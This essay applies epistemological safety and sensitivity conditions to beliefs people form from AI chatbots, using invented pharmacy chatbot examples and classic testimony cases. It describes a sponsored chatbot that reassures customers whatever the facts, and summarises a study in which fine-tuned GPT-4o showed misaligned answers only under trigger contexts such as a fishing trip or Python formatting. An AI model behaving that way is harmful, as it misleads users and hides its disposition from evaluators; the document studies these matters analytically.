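# When is a belief induced by an AI system safe? Counterfactual conditions on the persuader

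## What it means for a belief to be safe

Epistemologists call a belief safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. They developed the idea using clocks and thermometers, but it applies equally to beliefs that people get from AI systems. Suppose a homeowner sends a chatbot photographs of a damp ceiling and asks whether her roof needs replacing. The chatbot says it does, citing the age of the tiles, the shape of the stain and the cost of waiting. She is convinced, and the answer is true. But her belief is not safe, because the chatbot would have recommended a new roof, with equally convincing reasons, even if the only fault had been one slipped tile.

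It is hard to say that the chatbot served her well. She ends up with a true belief and spends her money sensibly, but only because her roof happens to need replacing. If the damp had come from a slipped tile, she would have paid for a roof she didn't need. Each of the chatbot's reasons may be accurate and relevant, but if it could have found similarly good reasons for replacing a sound roof, she learns little from them about her own. Judging the chatbot's help therefore requires asking what it would have led her to believe if the circumstances had been different.

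The hearer is the person who comes to believe a claim, p, which here is that the roof needs replacing. The persuader is the system or person whose output leads the hearer to believe p, whether or not it aims to persuade.

### The stopped clock

Someone looks at a clock that reads noon and believes that it is noon. She is right, but she doesn't know that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a good reason for her belief, since clocks are usually right. Bertrand Russell used a case of this kind in 1948, as *Knowing What Knowing Is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) recounts. He returned to it in *My Philosophical Development*, concluding that such a person has "a true belief as to the time, but not knowledge". Edmund Gettier made the general point famous in 1963, with cases in which people reason sensibly to a conclusion that turns out to be true by accident.

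In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Bin Zhao compares the stopped clock with a working one. At noon, both clocks read noon, and both owners believe the truth. Neither can tell the cases apart by what she sees. The difference shows only in what they would have believed had they looked a minute earlier. The owner of the working clock would have believed that it was 11:59, while the owner of the stopped clock would have believed, falsely, that it was noon.

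### Possible worlds and nearness

Philosophers use possible worlds to describe what would have happened. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone, though the plain word "situation" is usually enough. The more closely a situation resembles the actual one, the nearer it is. Pritchard (2012), in *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology*, explains nearness with a sniper's bullet. If the bullet misses a man by inches, the situation in which it kills him is very near, because little would have had to change. If it misses by many feet, that situation is further away, and he was in less danger.

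The neighbourhood of the actual situation is the set of situations close enough to it to matter, but nobody has defined its border sharply. According to 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, the philosopher John Hawthorne finds several competing views inside what looks like one theory of safety, partly because its defenders interpret closeness differently. Closeness also doesn't reduce to probability. Williamson (2009) argued in *Probability and Danger* that safety has a modal structure, so a small chance of error differs from a remote possibility of error.

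The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* sets out two fixed points about the nearness of possible worlds that bear on persuasion. One is that nearness is relative to the time when the belief forms. Someone who read in May 2009 that London would host the 2012 Olympics was in much the same position as a counterpart in a world where the British economy later collapsed and the Games were never held. The two worlds count as near in 2009, however much they differ by 2012.

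A near situation also need not have the same past as the actual one. Sally walks into a showroom and sees red shoes under red lights. If the owner could easily have put out white shoes that morning, the white-shoe situation counts as near, although it diverged from the actual one before she arrived. Otherwise, any true belief about a settled matter would automatically be safe. The condition of the homeowner's roof was likewise settled before she wrote to the chatbot, but the situation in which it had only a slipped tile may still count as near.

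### Sensitivity and safety

Two conditions use this apparatus to say what the owner of the stopped clock lacks. The older one is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not have held it, formed in the same way, had it been false. Becker and Black trace the idea to Fred Dretske in 1971 and Alvin Goldman in 1976, though most people associate it with Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* of 1981. If B(p) stands for the hearer's believing p by the method she actually used, Nozick's condition is

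¬p □→ ¬B(p)

where ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "if the left side were so, the right side would be so". To apply it, one goes to the nearest situation in which p is false, keeps the method the same, and checks whether the hearer still believes p. The stopped clock fails. In the nearest situation where it isn't noon, she looks a minute early or late and believes it is noon anyway.

Ernest Sosa's version of safety, from 1999, runs in the other direction:

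B(p) □→ p

A belief that p is safe if p would be true were the hearer to believe it by this method. This is the contrapositive of Nozick's condition. The two would be equivalent if they were ordinary "if" statements, but a counterfactual can be true when its contrapositive is false. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, it is true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. But it is false that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too, because he would gladly have gone without her.

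Lewis's account of counterfactuals would also make Sosa's condition trivial, because it counts a counterfactual as true whenever both of its halves are actually true. Every true belief would then pass. Sosa, like Nozick, rejects that rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he requires p to be true in all near situations in which the believer holds p by the same method. Situations in which she forms no belief don't count against safety. If the homeowner had closed the chat window before reading the answer, she would have believed nothing about her roof, so that possibility doesn't make her actual belief any less safe.

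Timothy Williamson is as strict as Sosa about error. He wrote in 2000 that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". But he warns that which cases count as similar depends partly on whether we are already inclined to say that the person knows, so he does not offer safety as a test that works without prior judgements about knowledge. Duncan Pritchard does want a condition that is independent of those judgements. His version in *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge* (2013) allows no false belief in the very nearest situations and becomes more tolerant as situations become more remote. All three agree that the owner of the stopped clock has an unsafe belief.

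Pritchard retells a case that Sosa devised to separate safety from sensitivity. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and a few moments later believes that it has reached the basement. The chute has never failed, and staff maintain it well. His belief is safe because the bag could not easily have stuck. It is also insensitive, because he would still have believed it if the bag had snagged on the way down. Most people would say that Ernie knows where his rubbish is, and Pritchard takes this as a strong reason to prefer safety to sensitivity. Much of what we know about things out of sight rests on similar track records, and would not count as knowledge if knowledge required sensitivity.

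A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In an example from Goldman, Mary takes her temperature with a bad thermometer, which happens to give the correct reading of 38°C. In the nearest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in a situation only slightly less near, she reads the thermometer and gets her temperature wrong, so her belief is unsafe.

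On the strict versions of safety, how safety relates to sensitivity depends on where p is false. If p is false somewhere in the neighbourhood while the hearer uses the same method, a safe belief is also sensitive, because the hearer does not believe p in any such situation, including the nearest. If p is false only outside the neighbourhood, the hearer cannot falsely believe p within it, so the belief is safe however badly the method would have done further out.

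"It would have said the same even if it had been false" is a complaint about sensitivity, and it holds whatever state the homeowner's roof is in. Whether her belief is also unsafe depends on how easily it could have been false. If the roof was a borderline case, it could easily have been in slightly better condition, and she could easily have believed something false. If the roof had been caving in for twenty years, it could not easily have been sound, so her belief is safe by Sosa's definition, even though the chatbot would recommend a new roof to anybody.

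### The same way of forming the belief

That last verdict seems too favorable to the chatbot, and the usual remedy is to specify the method of forming the belief more fully. Both conditions have to refer to the method anyway, as Nozick saw from the example of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her that he was fine, and she would have believed them. She still knows that he is well, because she is looking at him. What she would have believed on the family's word doesn't matter, because she would have formed that belief by a different method.

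But a method can be described broadly or narrowly. The grandmother's method could be "looking" or "looking at a familiar face, close up, in good light." A broad description covers many situations, including ones where the method goes wrong, so it can imply that people lack knowledge they obviously have. A narrow description can exclude the errors that made the belief lucky. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and Zhao notes that they have no ready-made solution to it.

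They also disagree about whether a method includes things outside the believer's head. If someone reads the time from a working hall clock that could easily have stopped that morning, the belief is unsafe if the method is "reading the hall clock". It is safe if the method is "reading a working clock", because that description excludes every situation in which the clock stopped. Williamson individuates methods finely and by external facts. He holds that believing a woman is married because of her ring is one method if she wears her ring reliably and another if she does not, and the believer may be unable to tell which method they are using. Methods can't be individuated this way without limit, since a method described as "reading a clock that is right" would make every true belief safe.

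A definition of safety has to specify which beliefs count. In a case of Pritchard's that Zhao discusses, Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that produces random answers. It shows 156, which is correct. Because 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible situation, he could never believe this answer and be wrong. His belief is therefore trivially safe by Sosa's definition, even though he was right only by luck. The same problem arises with any robust truth, meaning one that holds in every neighbouring situation, whether it is a theorem or a settled fact of history.

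Pritchard answers that the test should cover whatever the hearer would have believed by the same method, even if it is a different proposition. Mathema could easily have believed that the sum was 157, so his belief is unsafe after all. The wider test also covers the other questions asked by the owner of the ruined roof. If the same chatbot could easily have misled her about the wiring, her true belief about the roof is unsafe too. How far to widen the test is again a matter of judgement. Without a limit, hardly any belief would be safe, because people could nearly always have gone wrong about something.

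### Honest speakers, dishonest speakers and persuaders

A safe belief is always true, because the actual situation belongs to its own neighbourhood. The speaker's honesty is a separate matter. If a man reads noon off the stopped clock and tells a friend in good faith that it is noon, he is honest and what he says is true, but his friend's belief is as unsafe as his own.

A lie can also give the hearer a true belief. In one of Zhao's cases, Tom asks his colleague Jerry whether a sushi restaurant is open. Jerry sees it listed as open on Google Maps, but he doesn't like sushi, so he lies and says it is closed. The map is out of date, and the restaurant really is closed. Tom's belief is true, but it is unsafe if the restaurant could easily have been open that day.

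Zhao also describes a stranger case. Roger asks his friend Novak, who claims to work for MI6, whether the service secretly keeps living brains in vats and feeds them normal human experiences. Novak wrongly believes that it does, and he lies to protect the secret, telling Roger that there are no such brains. On everything else he is reliable. Nobody has the technology to do this, so Roger's belief that there are no such brains could not easily have been false, and neither could anything else he might have learned from Novak. The belief seems safe even on the wider test. Zhao thinks that Roger is merely lucky and counts the case against safety theories. At the least, it is a reason not to treat safety as all a hearer could want from a speaker.

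Christian Piller doubts that safety is worth wanting in a belief at all. *Beware of Safety* (2019) distinguishes a belief's being safely true from a believer's being safe from error, and argues that only the second serves our interests. People want to be able to get the right answer, whatever it turns out to be. That fairly describes what the homeowner wanted from the chatbot, and it counts against the narrow test, which the ruined roof case passed. It is a weaker objection to Pritchard's wider test, which already considers the other answers she might have received.

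When a persuader induces a belief, the method that produces it includes the persuader's dispositions, meaning what the persuader would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions arise. Work on testimony already allows for this. Sanford Goldberg, whose book *Anti-Individualism* was reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, holds that a hearer gains knowledge from what she is told only if the speaker is reliable, she understands what the speaker said, and she can tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones.

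A persuader is harder to describe than a stopped clock, which shows noon at every hour, because its output may depend on who is asking and how they phrase the question. It also gives reasons fitted to its conclusion. The homeowner could follow those reasons without error and still hold an unsafe belief, because safety depends on what the chatbot would have argued if her roof had been in better condition. It also depends on how she would have responded. If she would have climbed a ladder, found the slipped tile and rejected the advice, she would not have formed a false belief even if the chatbot had argued for a roof she didn't need.

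## Stating the condition for an AI persuader

Epistemologists have begun to ask whether people should trust generative AI as a source of information, as Pritchard does in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026). None of them seems to have written a safety condition based on what an AI persuader is disposed to do, but work on clocks, calculators and human informants already contains the parts of one.

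### Strict and graded safety

To apply the strict definition of safety to a persuader, count its output as part of the way the hearer forms her belief. Her belief that p is then safe, relative to a neighbourhood N, if

there is no situation in N in which the persuader leads the hearer to believe p and p is false.

Since the neighbourhood N has no sharp border, anyone who calls a belief safe has to say which situations they counted. A single bad situation in N makes the belief unsafe. This standard is severe for chatbots, because most of them choose their words partly at random and so have some small chance of giving a wrong answer to almost any question. If N includes every possible run, hardly any belief they produce is safe.

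Some philosophers accept a looser standard. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, starts from a version on which p must be true in most of the nearby worlds where the subject believes it by the same method, and in all of the very closest. For a persuader it is more useful to replace "most" with a number:

graded safety = (situations in N where the persuader leads the hearer to believe p and p is true) ÷ (all situations in N where the persuader leads the hearer to believe p)

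Philosophers who study the reliability of belief-forming processes use a similar measure. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) use William Alston's definition, under which a type of process is reliable if most of the beliefs it would produce across the varied circumstances of ordinary life are true. A plain proportion counts an error in a very close situation the same as one further out, while the version Hirvelä starts from counts the closer error as more serious. To keep that distinction, the measure has to give closer situations more weight.

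Graded safety depends on how often p is true in the neighbourhood, as well as on what the persuader does and how the hearer responds. To leave out how often p is true, consider only the situations where it is false:

share of hearers misled = advocacy rate × uptake rate

The advocacy rate is how often the persuader argues for p in neighbouring situations where p is false. Experimenters can estimate it by asking a chatbot to defend false claims and counting how often it does. The uptake rate is how often the hearer comes to believe p when the persuader argues for it falsely. If either rate is zero, the persuader misleads nobody. The product of the two rates is a graded relative of sensitivity, because it measures how often the hearer is led to believe p in situations where p is false. Graded safety instead measures how often the hearer's belief is true in the situations where the hearer holds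 it.

### Two pharmacy chatbots

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether she can take two drugs together. It says that she can, and it is right. Neighbouring situations differ in her dose, the health of her kidneys and what else she takes. Out of 1,000 such situations, the combination is safe for her in 900. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The chatbot comes in two versions. Version A checks her details against a database of drug interactions. It calls the combination safe in 95% of the situations where it is safe and in 4% of those where it is not. Version B, which a drug company sponsors, always calls it safe. Customers believe either version 80% of the time, whether or not it is right.

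| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| True beliefs, from 900 situations where the claim is true | 684 | 720 |
| False beliefs, from 100 situations where the claim is false | 3.2 | 80 |
| Graded safety | 99.5% | 90% |
| Share of hearers misled where the claim is false | 3.2% | 80% |

Both versions fail the strict condition, since each would mislead some customers, but their graded figures differ. Version B's 90% is the share of situations in which the drugs are safe to take together, so a customer who assumed this without asking would be right equally often.

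Before the customer asks, the odds that the combination is safe are 9 to 1. If version A says it is safe, the odds rise to about 214 to 1, because A is 23.75 times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false (95% divided by 4%). If version B says so, the odds stay at 9 to 1. Yet B leaves more customers with a true belief, because A fails to reassure some who could safely take both drugs, so anyone who judged the versions by that count would choose B.

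Graded safety also depends on the uptake rate. Suppose version B's customers are nurses, who believe it 80% of the time when it is right but only 20% of the time when it is wrong. It then misleads 20 of them instead of 80, and its graded safety rises to 97.3%. The improvement comes entirely from the hearers, since version B itself is unchanged.

### When the claim could not easily have been false

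Now suppose the two drugs are harmless together for nearly everyone, so that the claim is false in only 1 of the 1,000 situations. Version B still says every time that they are safe. It produces 799.2 true beliefs for every 0.8 false ones, so its graded safety is 99.9%. That is higher than version A scored in the harder neighbourhood, although B has not changed and would still mislead 80% of customers in the one situation where the claim is false. If the claim were true in all 1,000 situations, B would pass even the strict condition.

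A robust truth can therefore make an indiscriminate persuader look safe. The same thing can happen without a persuader. Hirvelä discusses John Greco's example of Fred, who is colour-blind and believes correctly that the frog in front of him is green. Evolution has made every frog in the area green, and no other frogs could easily have got there. Fred's belief could not easily have been false, but he doesn't know the frog's colour, because he can't tell green from red. Many of the questions people ask chatbots also have answers that could not easily have been different, such as the date of a treaty or the boiling point of a solvent. A chatbot that would defend any date or temperature can still produce a safe belief when it happens to defend the right one.

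The share of hearers misled doesn't help here either, because there are no nearby situations where p is false and so nothing to count. One remedy is to look at the nearest situations where p is false, however distant, as the sensitivity condition does, but for a theorem there are no such situations. The other remedy is to look at claims other than p.

### Testing neighbouring claims

A belief fails Pritchard's wider test if the hearer could easily have formed any false belief in the same way. This test is a version of what philosophers call global safety or method safety. For version B, it covers what the chatbot would have told the customer about other combinations. If the sponsor's product is dangerous with several common medicines, B would have told her that those combinations were safe too, so her belief about the harmless pair is unsafe.

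Hirvelä gives an independent reason for widening the test. Suppose a football team wins 2–0 but would have won by more in most nearby situations. The exact score could easily have been different, but the team's fans were not lucky, because they would have been at least as pleased with the other results. To judge whether an outcome was lucky, we have to consider similar outcomes too. Likewise, to judge whether a hearer was lucky to believe the truth, we have to consider what else she might have come to believe.

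Philosophers disagree about how far to widen the test. Pritchard includes every belief formed on the same basis. Williamson includes any belief in a "close" proposition on a "close" basis, but he says little about what makes propositions close. Hirvelä points out that a close proposition can't just be one that is true in some nearby situation, because a false sum is not true in any situation. Hirvelä himself includes only beliefs that belong to the subject of the hearer's inquiry and come from the same virtuous method, which is one that draws on a real ability to get such things right.

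Hirvelä's restriction works well for a broken calculator that displays random numbers, since its user could easily have got a wrong answer to the sum she was working out. It works less well for version B. If the customer's inquiry concerns only one pair of drugs, and that pair is robustly safe, B could not easily have given her a wrong answer, because it always answers "safe". Its fault appears only if her inquiry also covers other drugs. A test confined to one question can therefore detect a persuader that answers at random, but not one that always gives the same answer.

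Bernecker (2018), in *Against global method safety*, argues that widening the test makes it too restrictive. In an example of his that Zhao discusses, Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar how a World Cup game ended, and he correctly tells her that it was a tie. Everyone in the bar is reliable about whether a team won, lost or tied, but they often get the scores wrong, and he could easily have told her a score instead. Mia seems to know that the game was a tie even though she could easily have believed something false about the score. Similarly, a chatbot might be reliable about which drugs are safe together but poor at giving doses in milligrams. Its mistakes about doses seem a bad reason to deny that a customer learned from it that her two drugs are safe together.

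Defenders of the wider test can reply that the score is an answer to a different question, or that Mia based her belief on the man's statement that the game was a tie, not on his word in general. Either reply lets the test handle this case, but it also narrows the test again, and version B would benefit from the same narrowing.

Bernecker has two further objections. Sometimes p is the only belief that a method can produce, so there are no neighbouring claims to test. And even basic reasoning seems to be more reliable on some topics than on others. Psychologists have found that people's success on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about checking an "if" rule, varies widely with the story used to present it. A good record on one topic may therefore be weak evidence of reliability on the next. Bernecker concludes that this kind of safety is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge. He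 would require the content of p to help explain why the method leads the believer to p. Version A reassures the customer because the database lists no danger for someone like her, which comes close to meeting that requirement. Version B reassures her because it has a sponsor, so it does not meet the requirement.

Zhao's main objection compares Novak, whose intended lie to Roger about the brains in vats turned out to be true, with a teacher called Stella, whose religious faith leads her to reject evolution. Stella considers it her duty to teach what the evidence best supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her school also requires her to pretend she believes it. Most philosophers would say her pupils gain knowledge from her, whereas Zhao thinks Roger is merely lucky. But in both cases the claim is a robust truth, and the hearer could easily have formed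 a false belief about what the speaker really thinks. If the test counts that false belief, it wrongly classes the pupils' belief about evolution as unsafe, and if it doesn't, it wrongly classes Roger's belief about the brains as safe.

The speakers' dispositions do separate the cases. If the evidence had supported a different account of human origins, Stella would have taught that account. Novak would have denied that the brains existed even if they had existed. In distant situations where their claims are false, his advocacy rate is high, while hers is low wherever the evidence would have followed the facts. But drawing the distinction this way requires looking beyond nearby situations and relying on something like sensitivity, which gave the wrong result for Ernie and the rubbish chute. So it seems best to use the misled share to describe the persuader and not as a further requirement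 on knowledge.

### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Nearby situations can differ from the actual conversation with an AI system in several ways. The facts might have been different, for example if the pharmacy customer had weaker kidneys. The chatbot might have drawn a different random seed, the number that determines how it samples its words, and so answered the same question differently. The customer might have written a different prompt, perhaps mentioning that she badly wanted to take both drugs. The pharmacy might have given the chatbot different standing instructions, such as to recommend the sponsor's products. Or the incentives behind the chatbot might have been different, for example if its developer had trained it to increase sales.

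Of these changes, only a change in the facts can make p false. If the drugs are safe for the customer, they stay safe whichever seed the software uses. With another seed, the chatbot might tell her that they are dangerous, and she might then believe a different proposition, which is false. So when the facts stay fixed, varying the seed, prompt, instructions or incentives affects only the wider test, which counts other false answers. When the facts vary, these changes also affect the narrow test, because they can alter how often the chatbot argues for p when p is false.

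Changing the facts is different from changing what the system observes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of belief for AI systems. Under it, a system believes a claim if it acts as though it observes that the claim is true and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false. Researchers can check this by changing the system's inputs. Version B would behave the same either way, so its behaviour gives no evidence of a belief about whether the drugs are safe. Version A would pass the check. But if its database were two years out of date, it would not observe a newly discovered danger and would keep reassuring customers. A persuader can respond well to what it observes and still have a high advocacy rate where p is false.

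A harder choice is whether to hold the persuader's dispositions fixed. Its policy is the rule from inputs to outputs set by its training and standing instructions. Changing only the facts, the seed or the prompt leaves the policy the same, but new instructions or incentives change it. Suppose the customer used version A, but the pharmacy had almost signed the sponsorship deal that morning, so version B would have answered her in half of the nearby situations. With A's policy held fixed, graded safety in the original example is 99.5%. If the policy varies too, graded safety falls to 94.4%, and the share of customers misled where the claim is false rises from 3.2% to 41.6%.

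Philosophers have argued about the same choice in cases without AI. In an example from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, someone drinks a glass of pure water next to a person who has just won the lottery. If that person had lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into the glass out of spite, and the drinker would still have thought it was pure water. Neta and Rohrbaugh say the drinker knows what is in the glass. Williamson agrees, because he thinks the belief has sufficiently different bases in the two situations. Hirvelä objects that, by the same reasoning, seeing a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes would give someone a different basis for her belief than seeing a fake would, so her lucky belief would count as safe. Pritchard takes a similar view of a reliable clock that could easily have been out of order, because he holds fixed that the clock is working. Hirvelä argues against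 him with the case of Tom, who takes his temperature with a thermometer he picked at random from a box and happens to have picked the only one that works. Tom doesn't know his temperature, although the thermometer he used could not easily have given a wrong reading.

If the pharmacy's website randomly sends each customer to version A or version B, a customer who gets A is in Tom's position, and it would be odd to ignore B. The sponsorship deal that fell through is more like the lottery. The difference may be that Tom chooses a thermometer in the course of finding out his temperature, whereas the lottery was over before the drinker formed any belief about the glass, though this is only a rough guide. The figures describe the adviser the customer actually had if the policy is held fixed, but they also reflect how easily she could have had a worse one if the policy is allowed to vary.

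### How finely to describe the method

The choice between "asking version A" and "asking the pharmacy's chatbot" is an instance of the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman set out in detail. In their example, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The events that produced her belief happened only once, so only the types of process they belong to can have a success rate, and they belong to countless types. One type is using her eyes, and another is judging a tree by the shape of its leaves. Because the window pane is a solid obstruction, the events also belong to the type "identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction", which people can rarely do. These types differ greatly in reliability, so a theory based on reliability has to say which one matters.

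The choice can change the verdict on a chatbot just as much. Suppose version A's advocacy rate of 4% is an average over the 100 situations where the combination is dangerous. In 90 of them, the danger comes from the customer's dose, and A wrongly reassures her 1% of the time. In the other 10, it comes from a herbal remedy she also takes, and A wrongly reassures her 31% of the time. If a customer takes the remedy and asks version A, three descriptions of her method are all accurate, but each gives a different advocacy rate. The rate is 31% for "asking version A while taking a herbal remedy", 4% for "asking version A", and 52% for "asking the pharmacy's chatbot" if the website chooses between the versions at random.

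A fine-grained description of a person's method can hide an error that clearly matters. Hirvelä imagines Sofia, who points at an apple in a fruit bowl and correctly believes that it is an apple. The apples in the bowl are real, but all the other fruit is convincing plastic. If her method is "looking at something that looks like an apple", she could not easily have gone wrong. But she could easily have pointed at a plastic pear and believed it was a real one.

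Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. It must select descriptions by a principle, not case by case to fit the verdict one already favours. Its verdicts must be plausible. It must not include an assessment of the belief in the description, as "asking a chatbot that had good evidence" would. They look for a solution in common sense, science and the context of the conversation, and judge the prospects "worse than bleak".

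Hirvelä thinks safety theorists need less than this. If only virtuous methods can produce knowledge, safety theorists need to distinguish only those methods, and he describes them broadly. Using a calculator is a reliable way to do sums, so someone with a faulty calculator is still using that method, and her possible errors count. By the same reasoning, if pharmacy chatbots were reliable in general, a customer of version B would be using a good method with a bad chatbot, and her possible errors would count too.

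"This persuader" has a fairly exact meaning for an AI system, because a developer can copy a model together with its instructions and run the same policy thousands of times, which nobody can do with a human adviser. But the developer still has to choose which questions, customers and circumstances to run the policy on, and version A's rate is 1%, 4% or 31% depending on that choice.

### Filters, finks and masks

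Running the policy is also an imperfect way to find out what a system is disposed to do. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would respond that way given the right stimulus. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes several kinds of counterexample to this analysis.

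C. B. Martin produced one kind in 1994 with his imagined "electro-fink", a device that senses when a conductor touches a wire. On one setting it instantly makes a live wire dead, so the wire is disposed to conduct electricity when touched but would not conduct if touched. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, observes that the device could be a fast circuit-breaker if it didn't have to work instantly. He adds a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell that will toughen it the moment anything strikes it. Until then the glass is exactly like the others from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis concludes that this one is fragile too, although it would not break if struck.

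Lewis repairs the analysis by bringing in the property that underlies the disposition, such as the structure of the glass. The glass is fragile because, if something struck it and it kept that structure for long enough, the blow and the structure would together cause it to break. But some interference prevents the effect without changing the underlying property. Packing material can stop a fragile glass from breaking, and an antidote can stop a poison from killing. Philosophers call these masks or antidotes. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, compares them with finks using the example of an irascible man who thinks that anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid whenever someone provokes him, his irascibility is finkish, because provocation removes it. If he just restrains himself, he is still irascible but does not show it.

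A safety filter on a chatbot works like biting one's tongue. Suppose the pharmacy keeps version B but adds a separate program that checks each answer against the interaction database. The program blocks 95% of the false reassurances and tells those customers to ask a pharmacist. The filtered service has an advocacy rate of 5% and misleads 4% of customers in cases where the claim is false, nearly as few as version A. The model behind the filter still produces a false reassurance every time. If the pharmacy instead switched customers to version A whenever they asked about a dangerous combination, this would be closer to a fink, because version B would not be running in the cases where it would have shown its disposition.

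Philosophers disagree about whether a well-packed glass is still disposed to break when struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say it isn't, and that it is disposed only to break when struck without the packing. Both views are useful for a chatbot with a filter, if we specify whether we are describing the model or the whole service. The customer receives the filtered answer, so the safety of her belief depends on the disposition of the whole service. Anyone who might copy the model and run it without the filter should care about the model's disposition, which every copy shares.

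The filter also protects the customer only against the errors it covers. As Bird notes, dimercaprol is an antidote to arsenic but does nothing for a cobra bite. A program that checks for drug interactions will not stop version B from recommending a dangerous dose, and it will miss a drug too new for the database. If she could easily have asked about such a drug, the filter does not make her belief safe on the wider test.

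David Manley and Ryan Wasserman analyse dispositions in a way that is closer to the advocacy rate. They propose that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where it receives the stimulus. On this view, a glass can be fragile even if it would survive in the cases where someone has packed it, and one glass can be more fragile than another. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there are infinitely many possible cases and no obvious way to count or weight them. The pharmacy example avoids this difficulty by stipulating 1,000 situations. In practice, whoever chooses the test questions decides how much each kind of situation counts.

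That choice can conceal a disposition entirely. Earlier work had shown that training a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it give dangerous advice or express hostile views on unrelated subjects. One proposed remedy is to mix in harmless examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this remedy in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the researchers told it they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said it was a fishing trip. The gap was wider for models trained on a mixture of ordinary chat and insecure computer code. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than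 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code.

The fish recipes may not be a true case of masking, since the training data taught the model to be harmful only where fish were involved. Another experiment is more like an attempt to remove a disposition the model already had. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest chat. After the second round of training, misaligned answers nearly vanished on the standard questions. With the Python format they appeared 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as on the standard questions, whereas the original model gave none. These experiments measured misaligned answers of many kinds, not false persuasion, so they don't provide an advocacy rate for any chatbot. But a tester who asked only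 the standard questions would have found almost nothing wrong with any of these models.

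## Human speakers who could easily have misled

Philosophers who study testimony can't rerun a human adviser, so they imagine speakers and stipulate what those speakers would have said if things had been different. They usually argue against the common-sense view that a hearer can come to know something by believing a speaker if, and only if, she knows it herself. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman 2019) compares the hearer to a customer who can't pay his bar tab, and whose friend can pay it for him only if the friend has money. The paper collects cases against both halves of the view, and many of them depend on how easily the hearer could have come to believe something false.

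### Speakers who don't believe what they say

The creationist teacher, whom Zhao calls Stella, first appeared as Mrs. Smith in a 1999 article by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Like Stella, Mrs. Smith rejects evolution but has to teach it and keep her opinion private. She studies reliable sources, writes accurate notes and teaches from them. Lackey thinks her pupils gain knowledge of evolution, though Mrs. Smith doesn't have that knowledge herself, because a person can't know what she doesn't believe. If Lackey is right, a hearer can learn from an insincere speaker who lacks the relevant belief, provided her statements are reliable.

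According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, Robert Audi objects that pupils who simply take Mrs. Smith's word are trusting someone disposed to deceive them when her job depends on it. In the 1999 version, she teaches evolution because the school requires it, so under a different school board she might have taught creationism just as carefully. Stella, in the later version, teaches whatever the evidence best supports. Both teachers' pupils believe a robust truth, so their belief passes the narrow test. But if the school could easily have chosen another syllabus, Mrs. Smith's pupils do worse than Stella's on the wider test.

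Other critics point out that the biologists whose work Mrs. Smith read are part of the chain, and they do know about evolution. Michael Dummett and several others therefore require only that the first speaker in a chain have the knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains. Graham's *Testimonial Knowledge* (2016) gives a case designed to block this reply. On a field trip, a creationist teacher who has mastered the science finds a fossil proving that ancient humans once lived in the area. She tells her pupils this, though she doesn't believe it herself, and they become the first people to know it. Tyler Burge answers that the knowledge is spread along the chain, since other people know what such fossils show. On this view, knowledge still has to come from somewhere, but the speaker doesn't need to have it.

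In Lackey's case of the consistent liar, the speaker is mistaken as well as insincere. After a head injury, Bertha starts lying about the wild animals she sees. A neurosurgeon can't repair the damage, so he adds a second lesion that makes her misperceive animals in a matching pattern. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and says that it was a deer. The surgeon tells nobody. Bertha tells Henry that there is a deer nearby, and he believes her. Lackey holds that Henry knows this, because Bertha's statements about animals are nearly always true.

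Henry's case calls for caution because Bertha's accuracy depends on two faults that cancel out. If either lesion could easily have healed without the other, she could easily have been wrong about almost every animal, and Henry's belief would be unsafe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article raises a different objection, that Henry could learn from someone like Bertha only if he knew that her reports were reliable. This is a weaker reason for caution, because his ignorance of her condition doesn't make him any more likely to be wrong.

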